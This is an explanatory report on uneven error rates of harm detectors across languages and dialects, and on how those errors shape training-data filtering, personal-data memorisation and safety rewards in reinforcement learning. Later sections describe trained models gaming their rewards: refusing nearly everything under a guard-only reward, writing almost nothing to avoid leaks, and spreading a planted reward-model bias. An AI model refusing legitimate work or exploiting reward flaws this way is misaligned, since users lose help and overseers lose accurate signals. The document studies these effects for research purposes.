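An auditor who counted only false flags would have overlooked the largest failure in the eleven-language test. The larger Qwen3Guard's false flag rates varied across languages no more than chance would explain. Its lowest false flag rate was in romanised Hindi, where its miss rate was highest. Sabadin and colleagues therefore advise platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

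Error rates at the threshold in use measure what users experience, while AUC shows whether a different threshold could help. At its usual threshold, the toxicity classifier missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 19% in romanised Hindi. Its AUC was poor in both languages, at 0.53 for French and 0.64 for romanised Hindi. A lower threshold for French would catch more hate, but it would flag harmless sentences almost as often as hateful ones.

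Among the guards, the small Qwen3Guard had an AUC gap of 0.20 between its best and worst languages. The two larger ones performed better on average but had wider gaps of about 0.3.

AUC can also overstate how well a detector performs in use, because it counts good separation at thresholds nobody uses. In 42 of 44 combinations, AUC was at least as high as the average of two accuracies at the detector's actual threshold, one on harmful sentences and one on harmless sentences.

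### What platforms disclose by language

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these figures down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template that requires accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports to use it covered the second half of 2025.

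Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked these reports for eight large social media platforms. The overall figures (%) and the breakdowns were:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 24 languages |
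| LinkedIn | 99.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 | 22 languages or by country |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | By country |
| Snapchat | 84.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | By country |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | By country |
| Pinterest | 92.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | None |

The entry for LinkedIn is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues give both descriptions. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content and used countries instead. But a figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, does not show how well a detector handles any one of them.

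YouTube's figures show that accuracy can reveal little about a detector's performance. If the company calculated all three figures on the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, so a program that flagged nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate. For advertisements, which YouTube reported separately, recall was 99.96%.

The recall figures are not a reliable ranking of the platforms. Under the template, companies report recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the harmful content that a detector left online. Each company has to explain its method, and different ways of finding missed content could produce very different figures. The required figures also leave out the sample size behind each rate, so readers cannot calculate how large a gap could arise by chance.

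The language breakdown covers only official EU languages, so it leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, which have millions of speakers in Europe. The template also does not separate dialects. Companies should describe how accuracy varies between demographic groups, but only "where possible". Officials were still discussing reporting problems when they met the largest platforms and search engines on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

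These rules apply to the moderation of online services, so they provide no error rates for the detectors that companies use to filter training data or reward a model. Language model developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, but a result for one language normally describes the finished model's answers. Even a very low rate of harmful answers in Swahili would not show how much Swahili abuse a detector had missed in the training data.

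## Filtering training data: whose text is removed and what is left in

When developers filter training data with a detector whose error rates differ between groups, the model trains on less of some groups' writing and on more abuse in some languages than in others.

### What two error rates do to a corpus

Suppose a fraction h of a group's documents is harmful. A filter catches a fraction r of the harmful documents (its recall) and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones. If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, the fraction of the group's documents that remains is:

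kept = h × (1 − r) + (1 − h) × (1 − f)

The first term is the harmful text that the filter missed, and the second is the harmless text that it let through. The harmful share of what remains, and the group's new share of the whole corpus, are:

harm left = h × (1 − r) / kept

new share = old share × kept / average kept across the corpus

The table applies these formulas to text that is 5% harmful before filtering.

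| Recall | False flag rate | Documents kept | Harmful share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 86.0% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 10% | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 67.0% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.0% |

When recall falls from 90% to 40%, the proportion of harmful text in what remains is nearly six times as high, although the developer deletes slightly less text. The last row describes a filter that detects nothing in a language, like the word list that matched nothing in romanised Hindi.

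A group's share of the corpus after filtering depends on how its losses compare with everyone else's. If a dialect makes up 10% of the corpus and the filter has the third row's error rates on it, but the first row's on all other text, the dialect's share falls to 8.0%. If the third row's error rates applied to all text, the dialect's share would stay at 10%, but every group would lose a third of its documents.

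Developers usually run several filters in a row, so small differences between groups compound. If each of four filters keeps 90% of one group's documents and 97% of another's, 66% of the first group's documents remain at the end, compared with 89% of the second's.

The developer also chooses the score above which a document is removed. In a 2025 post, Anthropic described scoring every document in a model's training data for harmfulness and deleting those above a threshold, which its researchers adjusted to balance safety against usefulness. A developer who chooses the threshold by overall results can miss a large loss for a small group, because a dialect that makes up 0.1% of a corpus barely affects the average.

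### The word list behind C4

C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages, is a well-documented example. Its creators deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. They sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. They read a small sample, in which 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. Most deletions in that sample were therefore defensible, but the list also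 removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with the program that the 2019 study of annotators had used to sort tweets. By those estimates, the list removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% in white-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same program to C4 with and without the word list. The program classed 447,032 of 395 million documents as African American English without the list, and 280,604 of 365 million with it. The list therefore removed about 37% of the documents classed as African American English, compared with about 8% of all documents, and reduced the dialect's share of the corpus from 0.11% to 0.08%.

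The word list is not the main reason the dialect is so rare in C4, since restoring every deleted page would raise its share to only 0.11%. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, because transcripts of everyday speech are not widely available online. Across the 12 corpora they studied, the dialect's share ranged from 0.0009%, in a collection limited to educational text, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered.

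The classifications are unreliable. Three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics or language technology checked a sample of the C4 documents. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave 0.9 or above. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names, and some were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole.

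The 37% is therefore the removal rate for a mixed pool of documents, most of which are not in African American English. Even so, the native speakers found the dialect more often in the deleted documents than in the ones that stayed, so the removal rate for genuine examples was probably higher than 37%. The list also changed the mix of grammatical features. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but was much rarer relative to the others afterwards.

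Much of the remaining text represents the dialect poorly. Of the remaining documents with features of African American English, the native speakers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by someone who speaks it. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The speakers also judged 29% of the remaining text inappropriate for a language model to produce, often because it contained listed words with asterisks or altered spellings. They rarely agreed about which texts were inappropriate, so the 29% is only a rough guide. Still, the list clearly deleted ordinary uses of the dialect and missed offensive ones.

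### Filters for language, quality and toxicity

Many creators of newer corpora score each document with programs such as toxicity classifiers, language identifiers and quality filters. Language identifiers estimate whether a page is in the wanted language. Quality filters measure how closely a page resembles text the developer trusts, such as Wikipedia, or use a language model to rate the page.

A group can lose text at any of these steps. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language identifiers are unreliable for minority dialects and less-resourced languages, so developers discard much of that text before any toxicity filter runs. Some quality filters keep text that a small language model finds predictable, which favours text similar to that model's training data. Others, trained on Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users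 recommended, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, with equal numbers classed as African American English and as white-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English documents average scores that made deletion more likely. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as one of their examples of good text.

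These average scores do not show how many documents each filter would delete at a real threshold. The sample may also include many documents that are not in the dialect. The dialect program gave each one a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the native speakers confirmed at most 31% of documents at that level. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have marked down many lists of search terms, which a developer would want to remove. Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on recorded conversations, tweets and song lyrics that represent the dialect more reliably. Most filters scored the conversations highest and the lyrics lowest, but this test had no matching white-aligned material.

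In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured removals directly, using five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most large corpora. A program found people's names in the pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers then applied seven filters to the roughly 128,000 mentions in each sample. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

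Mentions removed (%):

| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Quality, based on OpenWebText | 33.1 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
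| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 12.7 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 17.2 |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed text about women more often than text about men, although the differences for Perspective were tiny. Part of the gap comes from sexual material. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, so a developer may have intended many of the deletions. The deletions still change how often women appear in the remaining text and in what roles.

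The quality filters removed far more text than the others, and more mentions of men than of women, but they did not work against abuse. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. It therefore increased the share of harmful sentences in the corpus by about a quarter.

The study covers only people who have a Wikidata entry and whose names the program spaCy recognised. In earlier tests, spaCy found some groups' names less often than others', so the results may miss some of the people most affected.

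### Mentions of gender and origin

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to guard models and to ordinary identity words, such as "transgender" or "Mexican". The audit tested four filters and three guards on English sentences from Common Crawl. The filters were the C4 word list, the slur list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

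Sentences flagged (%):

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

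The C4 word list and the three guards flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters flagged both at similar rates or flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often.

The percentages are much higher than the rates at which filters delete text from the web. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's broader samples, the C4 word list removed only 2% to 4% of mentions. According to the audit, its percentages come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, but the figures do not quite fit that description. If every sentence had been flagged at least once, the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions, they add up to 77%.

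Choosing sentences this way may also exaggerate the gaps for the guards. Sentences that mention transgender people were more likely to be in the sample because of a sexual word, and the flags from two of the guards tended to match the sexual word list. The guards may therefore have been responding partly to sexual content. Matched sentences that differed only in the identity word would separate the effect of that word from the effect of sexual content, but the audit used naturally occurring text.

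The most extreme results concern Central America. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned the region's people or countries, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. The nationalities are not on the C4 list, so nearly all of these sentences must have contained another word that is, usually a sexual one. The audit does not report the number of sentences, but a rate of 0.2% implies at least 400. Many may have come from a few pornographic sites or from copies of the same advertisement. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would not reveal such repetition. These figures are therefore weak evidence that filters delete ordinary writing about Central America.

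Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of both keeping and deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

These percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong in general. The researchers chose many of the sentences because filters and guards disagreed on them, and such sentences probably include fewer clear cases of harm. The two students also cannot represent the full range of opinion on what a corpus should contain, and they agreed only moderately (an agreement score of 0.46). The direction of the result is still informative, because even stricter readers would probably have kept many of the flagged sentences.

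The filters also missed harmful text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard labelled between about 4,000 and 11,000 as unsafe. Two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which the filters were not built to detect. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or for how they represented people, and the filters were meant to catch much of this. Some of MD-Judge's flags may be wrong.

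### Names and addresses that stay in the corpus

A model can memorize personal details that a filter misses, because in training it can predict an unusual surname or a phone number correctly only by remembering it. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the public training data of Pythia, a family of language models. They then gave each model the text that came before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

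Subramani and colleagues say that most creators of large corpora do not filter personal details. Those who do usually search for fixed patterns, because detectors based on neural networks are too slow for so much text. A pattern can find an email address by its @ sign, but personal names have no fixed form, so everyone's names stay in a corpus filtered this way.

Uneven name detection matters more for smaller collections, such as customer messages or medical records that a company uses to train a model further. Models can memorise details from these records even when the details are irrelevant to the task. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists language and repetition among the factors that affect how much they memorise. Masking the details is only a partial remedy. In a test reported in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information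 from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), masking missed nearly half of the location mentions and also hid some medication quantities because they looked like birth dates.

If a name detector misses 10% of one group's names and 30% of another's, the second group has three times as many names left for the model to memorise, other things being equal. These experiments did not compare groups, so it is not known whether three times as many would also appear in the model's answers.

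Some apparent leaks of training data are good guesses based on clues in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* tested older multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers from its training data. Nearly all the successes came when the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a person's name or an almost identical fax number. Without such clues, success fell to almost zero in every language. The models had seemed to leak more email addresses in languages written in Latin script, probably because the names in the prompts shared letters with the addresses. A difference between languages in a test like this may therefore be weak evidence of whose data the model has memorised.

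A later experiment avoided most of these clues and still found memorised data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used 200 email addresses of employees at Enron, an American company whose emails became public during an investigation. They excluded addresses that follow the usual patterns, such as first name and surname joined by a dot. They then used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer 1,052 factual questions, such as questions about a person's date of birth as given on Wikipedia. None of the questions or answers contained an email address.

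| Model | Addresses recalled from a name, before → after | Real addresses listed on a general request, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 |

For the second measure, the researchers asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew, so the prompt gave no clue to a particular person. The models produced none of the 100 invented addresses used as a check. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused requests as often as before, so a developer who measured only refusals would not have noticed the change.

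A personal detail that a filter misses can stay hidden when the developer first tests a model and emerge after later training on unrelated material. Filtering can also shift risk from one person to another. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that removing some people's email addresses and retraining a model could make other people's addresses extractable. If a detector removes one group's details more reliably, the people whose details remain might face a higher risk than before, but this has not been tested with names. The experiment used only English-language emails from one American company, Enron, and did not measure how the effect varies between naming traditions.

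### Labelling text instead of deleting it

A developer can keep flagged documents and record what the detector found. RedPajama-v2 contains 20.8 billion documents with scores from several filters, and each developer who uses it decides what to leave out. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later.

Labels can also be more specific than "harmful" or "harmless". *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts harmful web pages by intent into "toxic" and "topical" pages. A news report about a racist attack and a post that encourages one might contain the same words, but with these labels a developer could keep the report and delete the post.

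Keeping the text makes errors easier to find and reverse. If a filter penalises a dialect, a developer can change the threshold or ignore that filter's scores, and outside researchers can count what each choice removes. Deas and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list because both versions of the corpus are public. Such openness has become less common. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers in recent years do not release their filters or the results.

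The scores are as biased as the detector that produced them, and the effect of a false flag depends on how the developer uses the label. If the developer excludes high-scoring documents, the result is the same as deleting them. If the developer instead inserts a marker before each flagged document to teach the model what toxic text looks like, wrongly flagged text in African American English could stay in the corpus. The model would see more of the dialect than after deletion, but might learn to treat it as toxic.

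## Detectors as rewards: how an error rate becomes a trained habit

A filter determines which text a model learns from, while a detector used as a reward scores the answers the model writes. Training then makes the penalised kinds of answer rarer. The detector doesn't penalise harm it misses, so the finished model can go on producing that harm, most often for groups whose names or language the detector handles badly.

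### One training step and where it leads

Many developers train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, often eight. A detector or another judge scores each one, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

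Training on the reward alone could leave a policy that repeats whatever scores highest. Developers usually prevent this with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, normally a copy of the model as it was before this training. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, who also prove that fairness in a reward carries over to the policy, give the usual objective:

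average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and KL measures how far apart their answer probabilities are. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets the reward dominate. For a prompt x, the policy that maximises this objective gives each answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on the policy. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy does better.

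An answer's final probability therefore depends only on its starting probability and its reward. If two answers start equally likely and get the same reward, they end equally likely, even if one is harmful and the detector missed it.

### What a penalty leaves behind

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop revealing the names of private people. A name detector checks each answer, and the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer it flags. Before training, a share p of the answers leak a name. The detector has recall t and a false flag rate f. Training multiplies the weight of a flagged answer, relative to an unflagged one, by κ = exp(−λ/β). κ is 1 with no penalty and approaches 0 as the penalty grows.

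| Kind of answer | Share before training | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, flagged | p × t | p × t × κ |
| Leak, missed | p × (1 − t) | p × (1 − t) |
| No leak, flagged | (1 − p) × f | (1 − p) × f × κ |
| No leak, not flagged | (1 − p) × (1 − f) | (1 − p) × (1 − f) |

Dividing the weight of the leaks by the total weight gives the leak rate after training:

p × (1 − t + κt) / [p × (1 − t + κt) + (1 − p) × (1 − f + κf)]

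Suppose there are 1,000 answers about members of each of two groups, and 200 answers in each set leak a name (p = 20%). The detector wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in both groups, and the penalty is strong enough to eliminate every flagged answer. In group A, the detector has a recall of 95%, so 10 leaks remain alongside 784 harmless answers, and the leak rate is 10/794, or 1.3%. In group B, recall is 70%, so 60 leaks remain alongside the same 784 harmless answers, and the leak rate is 60/844, or 7.1%.

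The detector misses 5% of leaks in group A and 30% in group B, a ratio of six. The groups started with equal leak rates, but training made the odds of a leak (leaks divided by harmless answers) exactly six times as high in group B as in group A, and the leak rate more than five times as high.

A weaker penalty leaves more leaks but a smaller gap:

| κ | λ/β | Group A leak rate (%) | Group B leak rate (%) | B ÷ A |
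|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 0 | very large | 1.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

Both groups gain from every increase in the penalty, but group B gains less. Published error rates for guard models give gaps of a similar size. If a policy began with 20% harmful answers in both English and Hindi, and a developer trained it with a strong penalty based on HaloGuard 2.0, the guard's error rates would leave 1.2% harmful answers in English and 6.0% in Hindi.

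Inequality from earlier stages multiplies the inequality from this one. If uneven filtering had left the policy with leak rates of 10% for group A and 30% for group B, the same strong penalty would reduce them to 0.6% and 11.6%, a twentyfold difference.

A developer cannot find this gap by testing the finished policy with the same detector that supplied the penalty. If the penalty is very strong, the only leaks left are those the detector misses, so the test would show no leaks in either group.

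The missed leaks also become slightly more common. In group B they made up 6% of answers before training and 7.1% after it, because the probability taken from flagged answers has to go to the others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's frequency = covariance(ω, s)

Here, s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. A trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not the reward was meant to encourage it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. The equation closely tracked changes in how often the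 model followed wrong suggestions.

### Scattered misses and names that are always missed

The example assumes that the detector's misses are scattered. The detector might recognise a person's name in "I spoke to Blessing Okoro" but miss it in a list, so everyone in group B ends up with a leak rate of 7.1%.

Now suppose the detector recognises 70% of group B's names every time and the other 30% never. A strong penalty then reduces the leak rate to zero for people whose names the detector recognises. For the others, the rate stays at about 20% (20.3% by the formula, because the penalty also removes a few harmless answers). The group average is 6.1%, slightly lower than with scattered misses, although 30% of the group has gained no protection.

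GRPO trains a model on the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If the detector never recognises a person's name, prompts about that person don't train the model to avoid leaks. With a leak rate of 20%, eight answers to such a prompt include at least one leak 83% of the time, but the leaking answers score the same as the harmless ones. Adding more prompts about the same people would not help.

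*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic rewards, includes evidence that errors cluster in this way. In one study it describes, a checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

Errors that are random each time have a much milder effect. Imagine a detector that, in effect, tosses a weighted coin whenever it reads a leak, so that it can flag a sentence once and pass the identical sentence later. No leak is then safe from the penalty. Over many readings, a leak costs λt on average and a harmless answer costs λf, and the odds of a leak become

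odds after = odds before × κ^(t − f)

With κ at 0.01, the leak rates would be 0.3% in group A and 1.1% in group B, compared with 1.5% and 7.3% when the detector consistently misses the same sentences. An even stronger penalty would bring both close to zero.

The quantity t − f is called Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantage of good answers over bad ones is proportional to J. Training therefore favours good answers when J is positive and bad ones when it is negative.

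In most experiments on mathematics and programming, random reward errors did limited damage. Gupta and Joshi report that a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a programming model's best score was 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of good programs and accepted 5% of bad ones. It was 0.869 when both rates were 30%, although each result comes from a single training run. But another model in Gupta and Joshi's survey collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

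This tolerance does little to help people with unfamiliar names, because most detectors give the same text the same score every time, and their errors depend on the name, the language and the words around it.

### False flags and a dialect's share of answers

False flags make harmless kinds of answer rarer. Suppose a share d of the policy's harmless answers are in a dialect, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction f₁ of them and a fraction f₂ of the other harmless answers. After training, the dialect's share is

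d × (1 − f₁ + κf₁) / [d × (1 − f₁ + κf₁) + (1 − d) × (1 − f₂ + κf₂)]

One of Sap and colleagues' Twitter classifiers had a false flag rate of 46.3% for African American English and 9.0% for white-aligned English. If training penalized flagged answers very strongly at these rates, a dialect with the higher rate that started with 10% of a chatbot's answers would fall to 6.2%. The rates come from tweets, so the figures for a chatbot's answers could be quite different.

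With a very strong penalty, the calculation is the same as for filtering training data. As with the name leaks, the effect depends on whether the errors are scattered. If the classifier reacts to particular words, the model stops giving answers that contain them but keeps the rest of the dialect. If it reacts to the grammar, it may flag nearly every answer in the dialect, and the model could almost stop using the dialect.

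The formula applies to each prompt separately, so how much of its share a language or dialect loses depends on what else the policy might have written. A user who writes in African American English might at first get half the answers in the dialect and half in standard English. The same error rates would cut the dialect's share from 50% to 37%. A user who writes in Hindi usually gets answers in Hindi, so false flags cannot reduce Hindi's share much. Instead, the policy would shift towards Hindi answers that the detector rarely flags, such as refusals or vague replies.

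A reward model can have a stronger effect than a classifier that only flags some answers, because it scores every answer. If it scores a dialect even slightly lower, training can turn the small difference into a large one. Suppose two kinds of answer start out equally common and differ by 0.5 in reward. The lower-scoring kind falls from 50% of answers to 27% with β at 0.5, and to 0.7% with β at 0.1.

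In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this effect with the word "AI". They trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word, then had GPT-4.1 rank its answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In closely matched pairs, GPT-4.1 ranked the answer without the word higher 79% of the time, but a reward model trained on the rankings scored the answer with the word higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. That share did not grow when Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word and answer quality.

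The researchers built the link deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. The reverse could happen to a dialect. If nearly all the best answers in the preference data were in standard English, a reward model could learn to reward standard English as well as good answers, even if no annotator objected to the dialect.

### Guard models as safety rewards

The Qwen Team used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to train a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards. The simpler one gave an answer 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning behind it "safe", and 0 otherwise. The second combined Qwen3Guard with a reward model for helpfulness. An answer labelled unsafe scored −10 or lower, and a refusal scored −5 or lower. Other answers received their helpfulness score.

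The team judged the results with models other than Qwen3Guard, to avoid rewarding the chatbot for having learned the guard's weaknesses. These are the results with the chatbot's reasoning mode switched off:

| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B (%) | Safe according to WildGuard (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Guard reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Guard and helpfulness | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

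When the guard was the only reward, the chatbot became safe mostly by refusing. The combined reward avoided this, but the two judges gave different estimates of the remaining harm. WildGuard, another guard model, rated 1.9% of the answers unsafe, while the general model Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. Qwen3-235B was already the stricter judge before the chatbot was trained, so its standards may explain much of the difference. Some of the answers it rated unsafe could also be of a kind that guard models tend to miss.

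The team did not report these results by language. The guard's results on answers suggest that the inherited gap might be small. On PolyGuard's translated test, the 4-billion-parameter version, counting "controversial" as unsafe, had an F1 of 0.793 in English and between 0.760 and 0.790 in the eight other languages listed separately. On the native-written eleven-language test, however, both sizes of Qwen3Guard did much worse in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English. A chatbot trained mainly on English may write Hindi that resembles a translation, which would make the translated test the better guide. The native-written test would be more relevant if the chatbot writes the way people do online.

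Developers can also use the guard's confidence as the reward. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the safety reward is the probability that a guard gives to the label "safe", divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". This reward has no threshold, so if the guard scores every answer in a language 0.2 too high, the error does not affect training. Z(x) cancels any amount added equally to every answer's reward.

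How much training reduces harmful answers depends on the gap between the guard's scores for harmless and harmful ones. Suppose that in English the guard gives harmless answers 0.95 and harmful ones 0.05, while in another language it gives them 0.80 and 0.50. It scores every harmless answer above every harmful one in both languages, so the AUC is 1. But with β at 0.3 and 20% harmful answers at the start, training reduces the harmful share to 1.2% in English and 8.4% in the other language. A guard that is less confident in a language can therefore protect that language's speakers less, even if it makes no ranking errors. The same would happen with a toxicity classifier whose score is subtracted from the reward as a penalty.

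Researchers also use guard models to evaluate safety methods that don't involve a reward. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), for example, changes some of a model's parameters directly. It uses the larger Qwen3Guard to count unsafe answers to 313 prompts in each of eight languages. For one small model, the count fell from 6 to 0 in English and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. If a developer used the same guard for both reward and evaluation, the languages where the guard works worst could appear to improve the most.

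### Anonymisers trained against an attacker

Some developers use reinforcement learning to train anonymisers, programs that rewrite a text so that readers cannot work out facts about its author, such as age, occupation or birthplace. A language model judges the rewrites by acting as an attacker and trying to infer those facts.

*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on examples of both anonymising and attacking, then kept a fixed copy as the attacker for reinforcement learning. A rewrite earned 1 if the attacker guessed the fact wrongly and 0 if it guessed correctly, and this score counted equally with one for similarity to the original text. Training on examples raised the share of facts that stayed hidden from 52.5% to 62.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 63.7%.

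*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) also used a frozen copy of the model as both the attacker and the judge of whether the rewritten text was still readable and faithful. The reward penalises every confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong. A rewrite scores −1 if it loses too much meaning, or if it is less than half or more than twice the length of the original. Without the length limit, the policy learned to avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

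The protection varied greatly by type of fact. In texts that revealed facts only indirectly, a stronger attacker, GLM-5, could infer the author's location 89% of the time before anonymisation and 21% of the time after it. It could infer income 52% of the time before and 46% after. The training attacker may have been bad at spotting clues to income, or GLM-5 may have guessed common income levels from few clues.

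Both studies used invented profiles and did not compare communities. An attacker that recognises American places and jobs better than Malaysian ones would penalise American clues more reliably, and the anonymiser could learn to remove those clues more thoroughly.

### Generalisation and evasion

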